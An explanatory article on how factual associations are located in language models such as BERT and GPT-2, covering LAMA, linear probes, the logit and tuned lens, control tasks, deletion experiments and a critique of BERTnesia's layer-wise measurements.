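# Where language models store facts, and how probes locate them

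## What is a factual association, and what would it mean to store one in a layer?

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict words from the words around them. Given "The capital of Ireland is", the model will usually predict "Dublin". It has no built-in table of capitals and doesn't consult a database while it runs, so whatever links Ireland to Dublin must be in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers have been trying to locate such links since about 2019, first in Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2, which are small by today's standards, and later in larger models.

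A factual association is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), that a model can complete from a prompt. Knowledge bases such as Wikidata store facts in this form. A language model takes only text, so researchers turn the triple into a cloze prompt, a sentence that states the fact with a blank in place of the object, such as "The capital of Ireland is __". The template "The capital of X is Y" yields a prompt for every country. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) uses the Ireland triple and prompt to explain its search for single units in BERT that express a fact.

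In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) define a model as knowing a fact if it can predict the missing object in a sentence that expresses it. This definition concerns only the model's output, and it ties the fact to a particular wording and direction. A Wikidata query can start from Dublin as easily as from Ireland, but a language model may complete a sentence in one direction and fail in the other. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained on "A is B" could not infer "B is A".

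### Inside a transformer

BERT and GPT-2 are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, 768 numbers long in the smaller versions of both models. The model's layers then update these vectors in sequence. The vector for one token after a given layer is called a hidden state. If each word of "The capital of Ireland is" counts as one token, a model with 12 layers produces 60 hidden states for the prompt, so the claim that "layer 9 of 12 holds the fact" is incomplete unless it also specifies the token.

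Two tokens matter most. The last subject token is the final token of the subject's name, here "Ireland". The answer position is the token at which the model predicts the object. In BERT this is the mask that fills the blank, and in GPT-2 it is the last token of the prompt, here "is".

Each layer has two parts. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens, and information about "Ireland" can reach the answer position only through it. The MLP sublayer works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one weight matrix to get a longer list of numbers (3,072 in BERT-base), passes these through a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. Dai and colleagues searched for facts in the units of the longer list, called neurons, because they viewed an MLP sublayer as a kind of memory with keys and values.

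Neither sublayer overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it:

h(n) = h(n−1) + a(n) + m(n)

Here h(n) is the hidden state of one token after layer n, a(n) is what that layer's attention sublayer adds, and m(n) is what its MLP sublayer adds. The hidden state at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, a decoding head turns the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

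The sum is a simplification because transformers also rescale their vectors, an operation called layer normalization that Elhage and colleagues leave out. GPT-2 normalizes a copy of the vector before each sublayer, so the stream itself remains a plain sum. BERT follows the original transformer design and normalizes after every addition, so each later layer also rescales what earlier layers contributed.

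The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that layers add vectors to the stream, but their outputs are not proportional to their inputs. Changing the stream after layer 5 of 12 changes what each of layers 6 to 12 computes, because the non-linear function and the normalization both act on the altered vector. Subtracting a contribution from the sum therefore doesn't give the effect of deleting it, which can only be found by running the model again.

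### BERT and GPT-2

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a base model with 12 layers and a large one with 24. The training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, masks most of them, and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the originals. Attention runs in both directions, so the hidden state at a masked position can draw on the words before and after it.

GPT-2 learns to predict the next token, and each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained four sizes, with 12, 24, 36 and 48 layers. The smallest is called GPT-2 small and the largest GPT-2 XL. BERT-base and GPT-2 small have the same number of layers and the same vector length, so they are natural to compare.

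The difference in direction affects where a fact can be. In the prompt "Ireland has its capital in", the word "capital" comes after "Ireland", so GPT-2's hidden state at "Ireland" cannot reflect it at any layer. Whatever the model has assembled there is about Ireland in general. BERT reads in both directions, so its hidden state at "Ireland" may already reflect the whole prompt. A result at the last subject token therefore means something different in the two models, even at the same layer number.

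### LAMA, the reason to think there was something to find

Petroni and colleagues built LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), a test to compare language models with knowledge bases. Its largest part, T-REx, takes 34,039 facts in 41 relations from Wikidata. The team wrote one template per relation by hand and kept only facts whose object is a single token. Without further training, every model ranked the same list of about 21,000 candidate words. The score, P@1, is the share of prompts for which the correct object ranks first. Where a subject has several correct objects, the team removed all but the one being tested from the list before ranking.

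They compared BERT with two baselines. The first ignores the subject and ranks words by how often they occur as objects of the relation in the test data. The second is a relation extraction system, a conventional program that extracts triples from text. It was given the Wikipedia sentences that state the facts, plus an oracle that matched names for it. The scores below are percentages on T-REx.

| | All relations | One-to-one | Many-to-one | Many-to-many |
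|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 31.1 | 68.0 | 32.4 | 24.7 |
| BERT-large | 32.3 | 74.5 | 34.2 | 24.3 |
| Frequency baseline | 22.0 | 1.8 | 23.9 | 22.0 |
| Relation extraction with oracle | 33.8 | 10.0 | 33.8 | 36.7 |

BERT-large, without fine-tuning, came within two points of a system that was given the relevant sentences. The frequency row deserves as much attention as this main result. Always guessing the most common answer for a relation, such as English for the language a person speaks, would score 22.0, about two thirds of BERT-large's total, without any knowledge of individual subjects. On many-to-many relations, BERT barely beats this baseline.

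For one-to-one relations, however, guessing the most common object is nearly useless. Petroni and colleagues give the example of "capital of", where each country has a different capital. BERT-large still scores 74.5 on these relations. This score covers only two relations and 937 facts, but it is the best evidence in LAMA that BERT's weights hold something specific to each subject.

Many of the wrong answers were still the right kind of object. When asked who develops JDK, a Java toolkit developed by Oracle, BERT-large ranked IBM, Intel and Microsoft at the top. This is a first hint that the kind of object a relation takes and the correct object for a given subject might be separate pieces of information.

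Petroni and colleagues thought their scores were a lower bound, since another template sometimes drew out a fact that theirs missed. They also warned that the scores might overstate what BERT understood. It was trained on Wikipedia, very probably on the same sentences that support the test facts, and could have learned which objects tend to appear near which subjects without understanding the facts. Later work gave this warning some support. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review, lists studies in which BERT's accuracy fell sharply when the prompt included irrelevant statements or negations.

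GPT-2 was not part of the study. OpenAI had not yet released the large version, and the small one correctly answered under 1% of a standard set of questions. Radford and colleagues had removed Wikipedia from GPT-2's training text, so GPT-2 and the other model did not learn facts from the same pages.

### Decodable, stored, used

LAMA tests only BERT's final output. To say where a fact is, researchers have to look inside the model, and they can mean three different things by "where."

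A fact is decodable at a layer if a probe can read it from a hidden state there. A probe is a small model that researchers train on a language model's hidden states without changing the language model's weights. A fact is stored in a layer if that layer's own weights hold it and add it to the residual stream. The language model uses a fact from a hidden state if removing or replacing the information there changes the model's answer.

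An invented model with four layers shows how much these can differ. One direction in its vector space stands for "Dublin", and a probe reads the hidden state at the answer position of "The capital of Ireland is" after each layer. The probe can identify the answer only once the total along that direction reaches 0.75.

| Layer | Added along "Dublin" | Running total | Does the probe succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
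| 1 of 4 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 2 of 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | no |
| 3 of 4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | no |
| 4 of 4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | yes |

Layer 3 supplied three quarters of the signal and layer 4 an eighth, but a plot of the probe's success would show none until layer 4, the last of the model's four layers. A reader might well conclude that the fact is stored there. A slightly more sensitive probe, with a threshold of 0.65, would have placed the fact in layer 3 without any change in the model.

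Even the 0.6 does not show where the fact is stored. The MLP sublayer of layer 1 or 2 may have added the fact to the hidden state at "Ireland", and layer 3's attention sublayer may then have copied it to the answer position. In that case, the weights that store the fact are in layer 1 or 2, although it reaches the answer position in layer 3 of 4.

To test whether the model uses layer 3's contribution, we can delete it and see whether the model still answers "Dublin". The signal that remains may not be the 0.2 that subtraction predicts, because layer 4 would receive a different input and might add 0.5 instead of 0.1, or nothing. A probe may also find Dublin while the model answers "London", if the same hidden state ends with 0.9 along a "London" direction.

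Published work often conflates these claims. Wallat, Singh and Anand (2020), in *BERTnesia*, trained a separate decoding head for each of BERT-base's 12 layers, ran LAMA on each layer, and described the resulting P@1 as the amount of knowledge stored there. But they measured decodability at the mask. In one of their examples, the birthplace of Rocky Balboa, the correct answer "Philadelphia" ranks first at layer 10 but 26th at layer 12, so BERT's final prediction does not reflect it. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) treats such failures, in which the correct token is decodable but gets too little support at the final readout, as one source of false answers.

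None of this is controversial in principle. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the difference between available information and causal use as well established, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, urge caution in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network. In practice, researchers have been less careful. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, reports that they have taken a good probe score to mean that the representation is of high quality, that the information is easy to extract, or even that the model does its own task that way.

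Experiments that alter hidden states avoid this problem but have another. Suppose that scrambling the hidden state at "Ireland" stops the model from answering correctly. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) points out that this does not show what the state was doing. It may already have contained "Dublin", or it may only have identified which country later layers should look up.

### Four tests for a relation

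It can also be unclear what a model has learned, regardless of where it is stored. A model might complete "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin" because it represents the relation between a country and its capital, or because that string of words was common in training. For an internal state to count as a representation, *Representation in large language models* (2025) requires, among other things, that the state carry information about a thing and that the system be able to use that information. It accepts successful probing as a simple test of both. This standard is reasonable for representing something but too low for representing a relation, because a state that merely associates Ireland with Dublin would meet it. Four further tests address the relation itself.

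**The answer survives paraphrase.** A model that represents the fact should also complete "Ireland's capital city is" and "The seat of the Irish government is in" with "Dublin". Dai and colleagues built this into their method by using nearly nine templates per relation on average and keeping only the neurons that most templates for a fact had in common. Models often fail this test. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* cites inconsistent answers to rewordings of the same fact, and larger models still have the problem. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) put a false statement in the prompt and measured how far models kept to the answer they had memorized. Changing only the question template moved that measure by up to 95 percentage points. Passing the test proves less than failing it, though, because a bare association between "Ireland" and "Dublin" would also survive most rewordings.

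**The readout works for subjects it was not trained on.** *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a powerful probe may learn the task itself. Its answers could then reflect knowledge from its own training examples. The remedy is to train the probe on some countries and test it on others. This is a demanding test for capitals, because each new country has a different capital. A probe that chooses from a fixed list of the capitals in its training set cannot give the right answer for a new country, so the readout has to map into the language model's own vocabulary.

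**Changing the relation changes the answer.** A model that completes "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin" should not complete "The official language of Ireland is" the same way. The same test works on internal states. Dai and colleagues found that the neurons they had picked out for this fact responded much more strongly to sentences that call Dublin the capital of Ireland than to sentences that merely mention both. Word association alone would not predict this difference, since both names appear in every sentence.

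**Intervening changes the answer as predicted.** A drop in the probability of the correct answer is weak evidence, because almost any damage to a network causes one. If a hidden state represents Ireland as the subject of a question about capitals, then replacing it with the corresponding state for France should produce "Paris", not just something other than "Dublin".

A recent experiment comes close to this standard. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports single neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, that respond to one entity across varied prompts. Suppressing such a neuron erased the model's recall for that entity and left others intact. For most entities, activating the neuron was enough to bring back correct knowledge even when the prompt did not name the entity. The causal evidence was clearest in Qwen2.5-7B and varied across the other model families. The evidence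 is also about subjects rather than whole associations. A neuron that stands for Ireland would help the model recall the capital, the language and the currency, so something else in the model would have to determine which of these the prompt is about.

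## How does a probe read a fact from a hidden layer?

To look for "Dublin" inside a model, researchers run a prompt that mentions Ireland, save one token's hidden state after every layer, and apply a readout to each saved vector. Readouts differ mainly in how much they have to learn. One that learns nothing finds a fact only if the hidden state holds it in the form that the model's output uses. One that learns a lot can find facts in other forms, but it may also learn the capitals from its training examples.

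### From a hidden state to an answer

The standard trained probe is a linear classifier, which Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, write as

p(y | h) = softmax(W(h − h̄) + b)

Here h is the hidden state, h̄ is the average hidden state in the training set, W is a matrix with one row per possible answer, and b is a list of offsets. Each row produces a score for its answer, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers adjust W and b until the probe gives "Dublin" a high probability for Ireland's hidden state, "Paris" a high probability for France's, and so on. If the property is a number, such as a city's latitude, a single row w is enough, and the prediction is w·(h − h̄) + b.

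Although a linear classifier is simple, with 72 countries and hidden states of 768 numbers it can almost always fit its training set perfectly, however the countries are labeled. Only its score on other examples is therefore informative.

A decoding head, such as those that Wallat and colleagues trained for BERT's layers, is not limited to the capitals in a training list. In general form, it computes

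p(token | h(n)) = softmax(U(n) g(h(n)) + c(n))

where g is a small network, U(n) has one row per token, and c(n) is a list of offsets. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so if researchers train U(n) afresh for each layer, that matrix alone has some 23 million weights. This leaves ample room for a head to absorb facts from the text on which it trains.

The logit lens does away with training. It applies the model's own output head to an earlier layer, as though the remaining layers didn't exist. In the notation above, the formula in Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, is

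scores(n) = U LN(h(n)) + c

where LN is the model's final layer normalization, and U and c are the model's own and the same at every layer. The scores are called logits, hence the name. At the last layer, the lens simply reproduces the model's prediction.

The lens can miss information that a probe finds in the same vector. To choose between "Dublin" and "London", the head uses only one direction, the difference between its rows for the two words. Suppose this direction is (1, 0) in two dimensions, and the normalized hidden state is (0, 1) for Ireland and (0, −1) for Britain. A probe that learns to read the second number separates the two countries perfectly, while the lens, ignoring the offsets, scores the two words equally for both countries. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) documents a real case in Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published training checkpoints. Early in training, a probe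 could detect from the hidden state whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural before the model's own head expressed the difference.

The tuned lens tries to correct for this. It first translates the hidden state of layer n into the coordinates of the last layer:

scores(n) = U LN(A(n)h(n) + b(n)) + c

Researchers fit A(n) and b(n) to imitate the model's last layer without using the correct answers, so the lens has little chance to learn capitals. Nadaf used a restricted version in which A(n) can only stretch or shrink each number separately. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, the restricted version has about 8,000 parameters per layer, compared with nearly 17 million for an unrestricted matrix. However, it cannot rotate the vector, so it would not help in the two-dimensional example.

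A linear readout can also predict the object's output vector instead of a label:

ô = Wh + b, answer = the token whose row u in the model's U makes u·ô largest

Researchers fit a matrix W and an offset b so that Ireland's hidden state lands near the row for "Dublin" and France's near the row for "Paris". Every token has a row, so this readout can output a capital that was absent from its training examples. Its weakness is that, for hidden states of 768 numbers, W has 589,824 entries but there are fewer than 200 countries to fit them to. The linear relational embedding (LRE) also consists of a matrix and an offset for one relation.

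### Which token, and which subjects

The same probe can give different answers at different tokens. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) show this for spelling rather than facts in *Character Information in Language Models*. They trained linear probes on 16 open models to read properties such as a word's last letter or its length. One set of probes read the word's own tokens in a sentence with no question, such as 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence.' Another set read the answer position of a prompt that asks for the property.

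The probe could barely read a word's length at the word itself, where it beat a simple baseline by 0.003. At the answer position, with three worked examples in the prompt, it beat the baseline by 0.383. The word's last letter was already readable at the word itself, where the probe beat the baseline by 0.314, and 73% of that margin was present in the token's starting vector, before layer 1. Probing only the answer position would have revealed both properties, but not that only the last letter was clearly readable at the word.

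For facts, the corresponding choice is between the last subject token and the answer position, where "Dublin" may become readable several layers apart.

Some researchers average over tokens instead, which sometimes helps when a name spans several tokens. Acharya and colleagues read a word's last letter better from its last token (0.314 above baseline) than from the average of its tokens (0.177), but the average worked better for the first letter. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, average over the whole prompt, such as "The word A relates to B", so they have one vector per layer and can't tell which token held the information. Their prompt also contains both words, so their probe classifies a given pair of words, which is a different task from recalling a missing object.

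The split between training and test data matters as much as the token. To keep a probe from returning memorized labels, Diera and Scherp let no word appear in both sets, and Acharya and colleagues hold out whole words. Information can still leak between the sets, because a held-out word may end in a token that also ends some training words, and the probe may have learned about that token. Country names carry the same risk when a tokenizer splits off a shared ending such as "land".

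### From ranks to a layer

Readouts that score a list of answers or a whole vocabulary also rank them. Hits@k is the share of test prompts for which the correct object is among the top k, so Hits@1 is the same as P@1. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) gives partial credit for near misses. For Q prompts on which the correct objects have ranks r(1) to r(Q),

MRR = (1/r(1) + 1/r(2) + … + 1/r(Q)) / Q

The correct answer scores 1 if the probe ranks it first, 0.5 if second and 0.1 if tenth. In the invented example below, a probe reads four capitals at the answer position of a four-layer model. Each country's column gives the rank of the correct capital.

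| Layer | Ireland | France | Kenya | Peru | Hits@1 | Hits@10 | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 2 of 4 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 3 of 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 4 of 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

To sum up such a profile in one number, researchers give either the layer with the highest score or the centre of mass, which is the average layer number weighted by the score a(n) at each layer:

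C = (1·a(1) + 2·a(2) + … + N·a(N)) / (a(1) + a(2) + … + a(N))

C is (3 × 0.50 + 4 × 0.75) / 1.25 = 3.6 when the score is Hits@1, 3.4 when it is MRR, and 3.1 when it is Hits@10. All three scores use the same ranks, but the fact seems to appear earlier when the measure is more lenient. Diera and Scherp number layers from 0 and divide by the highest number, so 3.6 of 4 becomes 2.6 / 3 = 0.87.

The centre of mass has a worse problem, which affects reports that facts sit in middle layers. If a probe scores nearly the same at every layer, the centre falls near the middle whatever the model does, unless researchers first subtract the score a probe would get by guessing. Suppose a probe of a 12-layer model scores 0.50 at layers 1 to 11 by guessing the most common answer, then 0.60 at layer 12. The centre of mass is 6.6 of 12, even though the probe improved on guessing only at the last layer. Diera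 and Scherp's probe scores for GPT-2 were also nearly flat. The best layer beat the average over the 12 layers by only 0.04 to 0.05 on each relation, and the centres fell close to 0.5. They call the signal diffuse, which is a fair reading, and the results don't support calling it concentrated in the middle.

Choosing the best layer is also unreliable when scores are tied. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small models to track brackets and found that probes scored exactly 100% on two to four consecutive layers. In one four-layer model, the "best" layer was the third or fourth depending on the random seed. Jiang takes the earliest layer that scores within half a point of the maximum. Acharya and colleagues choose the layer on separate data because picking the best of many layers on the test data could inflate the result, though in their case the inflation was at most 0.019.

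### Did the probe learn the fact itself?

A probe's accuracy depends on what the probe can learn by itself as well as on the information in the hidden layer. Hewitt and Liang proposed the usual test for separating the two in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They measure what the probe can learn by itself by giving it a task that the information in the hidden layer cannot help with.

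Their original setting is grammar. A probe that labels "walk" as a verb may be reading grammatical information from the hidden state, or it may have memorized that "walk" is a verb. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) sets out the recipe for a control task in two steps. Researchers first assign a random label to every word in the vocabulary, so that "walk" might become an adjective. They then relabel the whole corpus accordingly and train the same kind of probe on it. Nothing about language connects "walk" to its new label, so success on the control task measures memorization. The quantity of interest is

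selectivity = score on the real task − score on the control task

Wang and colleagues draw the random labels with the same frequencies as the real ones, so a probe gains nothing from favouring common labels. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multi-layer probes with similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging.

Nadaf's study includes a factual version, with a two-layer network as the probe and Hits@10 as the score. For country capitals in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored 0.40 at layer 2 of 32. A control probe, trained on shuffled capitals, scored about 0.13, which leaves a selectivity of 0.27. For the colours of common objects, probes scored 0.82 to 0.88 across six models, but the control probes scored 0.88 to 0.99. There are so few colour words that ten guesses cover most objects, and a probe can learn which ten without using any information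 about the object. On the Llama base model, selectivity for colours was −0.06, so the capitals result is stronger evidence than the colours result despite its lower raw score.

The capitals result is less clear than its selectivity suggests. Nadaf tested the probe on countries absent from its training data, yet the probe's output layer was new and had to learn each answer from examples. If the score counts only a capital's first token, some correct answers may come from tokens that several capitals share, such as "San" or "Port", which would be easier to guess from a country's region. In that case, the hidden state holds information related to the capital but not the capital itself.

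The logit lens placed the capital among the top ten for under 6% of prompts, even at its best layer, the last of 32. The lens at the last layer gives the model's own output, so this result mostly shows that the model was not about to name the capital as its next word. Nadaf got the model to name capitals by adding a "function vector" to the hidden state at the last prompt token. This vector was the average hidden state after prompts with worked examples minus the average after prompts without them. Adding it at layer 4 raised accuracy on capitals to 0.88. Nadaf used the same vector for every country, so it could not have contained a particular capital such as Dublin. The model must have supplied each capital from the country's name, and the low logit lens results did not show that the model lacked this information.

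### When every test subject is new

Control tasks detect memorization, which only helps a probe when the items it is tested on also appeared in training. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best possible model for a control task memorizes every word it has seen and guesses the most frequent label for the rest. Suppose researchers assign Lima to Ireland at random and keep Ireland out of the training set. No probe, however powerful, can work out the assignment, so all control probes fall back to guessing common labels, and selectivity becomes roughly the real score minus the score for guessing. That was enough to expose the colour probe, but it does not reveal a probe that generalizes to new countries by reading something other than the fact.

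Several comparisons that take little compute fill the gap. The simplest is a majority baseline, which always gives the most common answer in the training set. Acharya and colleagues show that this baseline can be lenient. When they deleted the question about a word's last letter from the prompt, the probe at the answer position seemed to keep half its signal relative to the majority baseline. The remaining signal was −0.01 against a stricter baseline, which could predict the letter from the word's length and the set of letters in it. For facts, an equally strict baseline might predict a person's language from the spelling of their surname.

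Testing a probe on an untrained model, with the same architecture and random weights, shows how much the probe can do with the input alone. Random layers scramble names but still give each one a distinct vector, which a probe can learn from. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026), probes perfectly decoded the remainder of a number after division by 16 from a trained network, a random network and the raw digits. The numbers were in base 8, where the last two digits determine that remainder, so neither network had to compute anything. Results for the trained network differed from the baselines only on targets that combined several digit positions. Acharya and colleagues cite a similar arithmetic result from Grewal's *Decodability is not computation* (2026), in which a baseline with access only to the input nearly matched a probe on hidden states.

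The third comparison is a static embedding, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. Researchers can use the language model's own starting vectors or a separate set such as fastText. *Pareto Probing* (2020) ran its probes on BERT, fastText, random vectors and vectors that encode only a word's identity. It concludes that simple grammatical tasks reveal little about how much more BERT captures than such baselines, and recommends harder tasks. A static embedding is an especially strong baseline for facts, because texts about Ireland mention Dublin often enough for the two words' vectors to reflect the connection. If a probe reads capitals as well from the starting vectors as from layer 9 of 12, its success at layer 9 is no evidence that layers 1 to 9 supplied the fact.

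Another approach, used in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), measures how compactly the labels can be transmitted to someone who has the hidden states. The length of this description reflects the probe's complexity as well as its errors, so a probe that has to memorize its answers produces a long description even if it ends up accurate. This method doesn't need random labels, but a static embedding could still yield a short description, so the comparison with one is still necessary.

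### Prompts that learn

The same doubt applies to prompts. After LAMA, researchers searched for better templates automatically, using a separate set of facts as training data. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, extended this with OptiPrompt, which replaces the template's words with vectors and adjusts those vectors directly. It recovered a further 6.4% of the facts in LAMA.

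Zhong and colleagues then asked whether such scores are still a lower bound on how many facts a model stores, as Petroni and colleagues took theirs to be. The training and test facts are different triples, but they share a relation, and some answers to a relation are often much more common than others, as LAMA's frequency baseline showed. A few adjustable vectors could push BERT towards answering "English" to every question about someone's language, which would raise the score without BERT recalling any more facts.

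Researchers have run control experiments to separate what a prompt learns from what it helps the model recall. In one such control, they optimize the same prompt vectors for a network with random weights. That network has no facts to recall, so anything it gets right must come from the facts used to train the prompt. The pretrained model's score above this baseline is a better estimate of its knowledge than its total score. A higher score from a better prompt therefore doesn't by itself mean that researchers have found more facts in the weights.

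Trained prompts can learn arbitrary labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe on Hewitt and Liang's control task, which assigns each word a random part of speech. The probe reached 74.48% accuracy, 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. Measured by this gap, called selectivity, it was the worst probe in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the premise that accuracy on random labels is due to the probe alone. If it were, the probe should reach the same accuracy on any representation. A pretrained model that clearly separates words also makes random labels easier to learn, so low selectivity can partly reflect a good representation.

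### Deleting what the probe reads

Researchers can test whether a model uses a fact that a probe can read by deleting what the probe reads and running the rest of the model. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical properties from BERT's hidden states and measured how the model's word predictions changed. How well a probe could read a property was uncorrelated with how much the predictions depended on it.

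One reason may be that probes and models rely on different parts of the same vector. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model. The paper split the probe's direction into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It ranked the features by their weight in the probe and by their influence on the model's answer, and the two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Deleting features that ranked high on both changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features important only to the probe and 1% for random ones.

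The commonest form of deletion is cruder. Researchers take the probe's direction ŵ, scaled to length 1, and remove the hidden state's component along it:

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

If the model does badly after the deletion, researchers conclude that it needed the information, and if nothing changes, that it did not. Jiang argues that neither conclusion follows, because the information is still there. Suppose a hidden state holds the same value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deletion leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one trained on the altered states reads the second copy without loss. The model's performance collapses if later layers use the first copy, but does not change if they use the second. The size of the drop therefore shows which copy the model reads, not whether it could manage without y.

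Jiang read the hidden state at each token in small models trained on formal tasks, such as tracking whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s. After deletion, a refitted probe recovered its accuracy in every case checked. In one case, accuracy was 0.987 before deletion and 0.988 after refitting. On the bracket task, deletion reduced one model's performance by nearly a third, but the refitted probe was as accurate as before.

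The remedy is to erase more thoroughly, as Elazar and colleagues had already done. Researchers fit a probe, delete its direction, fit another to what remains, and continue until no linear probe beats chance. Jiang also deletes an equal number of random directions for comparison, since deleting enough of any vector does damage. The more thorough erasure reversed the conclusion. On the odd-or-even task, deleting a single direction had seemed to have almost no effect on a fine-tuned version of the 12-layer Pythia-160M. Deleting 256 of the model's 768 directions this way removed 71% of its accuracy above chance, while deleting 256 random ones removed 2.4%.

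Refitting takes little compute, and a deletion result is hard to trust without it, but it doesn't settle everything. Erasure in the pretrained models was usually incomplete: only 4 of 16 cases reached chance before Jiang's limit on the number of directions. Erasure also removes only what a linear probe can read, so information may survive in a non-linear form. One small model still solved the task after successful erasure.

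The method would be harder to apply to facts than to Jiang's tasks, which have at most 11 labels. A probe for 90 capitals can use up to 89 directions. Eight rounds of deletion could remove up to 712 of the 768 directions in BERT-base, and the model would then probably fail at any task.

Deletion and probing can also point to different layers. In the Pythia-160M model fine-tuned on brackets, the probe was most accurate at layer 12 of 12, but deleting its direction did the most damage at layer 8, a drop of 30 percentage points. In a larger Pythia model and a model of a different design, deletion also did the most damage at a layer below the one where the probe was most accurate.

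## In which layers of BERT can facts be read?

*BERTnesia* (Wallat et al., 2020) measured how well a readout can fill the blanks in LAMA's prompts after each of BERT-base's 12 layers. Wallat and colleagues extended the study in 2021, mainly with experiments on what BERT gains and loses when it is trained further for other tasks.

### A decoding head for each layer

BERT's decoding head is suited only to the hidden states from the last of its 12 layers. Wallat and colleagues therefore froze BERT's weights and trained a new head for each layer to predict masked tokens, as BERT itself was trained to do. The training text came from WikiText-2, which contains about 2.1 million tokens from Wikipedia. Each head has about 24 million parameters, more than a fifth of the combined total for BERT and its head.

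Every head started as a copy of BERT's own, which was already fitted to layer 12. This may explain part of the last layers' lead. In the 2020 version, heads that started from random weights did about as well as the copies in the early and middle layers but worse in the last few. The 2021 version reports that heads with random starting weights took longer to train but didn't perform significantly differently, so it's unclear how much the starting weights matter.

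The team then used the heads to measure P@1 at the mask after each layer, on T-REx and LAMA's three smaller sets. Google-RE has 5,528 facts about when and where people were born and where they died. ConceptNet has 12,514 common-sense statements, such as "Rocks are solid", and Squad has 305 questions rewritten as cloze prompts.

### Most facts become readable after layer 8

P@1 at the mask rises with depth, steeply after layer 8 of 12. Wallat and colleagues call the growth almost exponential. At layer 12 it reaches 29% on T-REx, close to the 31.1% that Petroni and colleagues reported for BERT-base. The trend is similar when the correct object only has to be among the top 10 or top 100, so the strictness of P@1 can't fully explain the late climb.

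Some relations depart from this curve. For about six of the 41 relations in T-REx, P@1 roughly doubles at layer 12. "Official language of" is readable only in the last two layers. Scores for "member of" drop in the last layers, and "diplomatic relation" isn't readable at any layer. Three of the 41 relations (7%) have their best score before layer 12.

Individual facts depart from this pattern more often. For example, the birthplace of Rocky Balboa can be read at layer 10 but not at layer 12. A test of the last layer alone would miss a sizeable group of such facts.

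### How much do the earlier layers add?

To measure the size of this group, Wallat and colleagues compared the last layer's P@1 with a total over all 12 layers. The table gives their scores for BERT in percent. The last column is the difference between the two scores divided by the total.

| | Layer 12 of 12 | All layers | Share missing at layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx | 29 | 34 | 15% |
| Google-RE | 10 | 15 | 33% |
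| ConceptNet | 15 | 21 | 29% |
| Squad | 13 | 20 | 35% |

The paper gives the missing share as 18% for T-REx and about 33% for the other sets. The rounded scores match the figure for the other sets but not quite the one for T-REx. Dividing the five-point gap on T-REx by 29 instead of 34 gives 17%, but the same method would give 40% to 54% for the other sets.

The study's headline figures are different again. Intermediate layers contribute 17% to 60% of the total knowledge, and about 24% on average. The range seems to include the fine-tuned versions of BERT, since the share on T-REx runs from 15% for BERT itself to 60% for a version trained to answer questions. The average fits BERT alone. Its mean score over the four sets of prompts is 16.75 at layer 12 and 22.5 in total, a difference of 26% of the total, which rounding could bring down to 24%. This average gives the 305 Squad prompts as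 much weight as the 34,000 or so in T-REx. Weighting each set by its number of prompts would lower it to roughly 18%.

There is a larger problem with the definition of the total. Both versions of the paper print it as a maximum over layers:

total P@1 = max(P@1 at layer 1, …, P@1 at layer 12)

Suppose layer 10 gets Rocky Balboa's birthplace right and the capital of Ireland wrong, and layer 12 does the reverse. Each layer scores 0.5 on the two facts, so the highest layer score is also 0.5, and layer 10 seems to add nothing. Its contribution shows up only if the maximum is taken for each fact separately. A fact then counts as known if any layer ranks the correct object first, and the combined score is 1.0.

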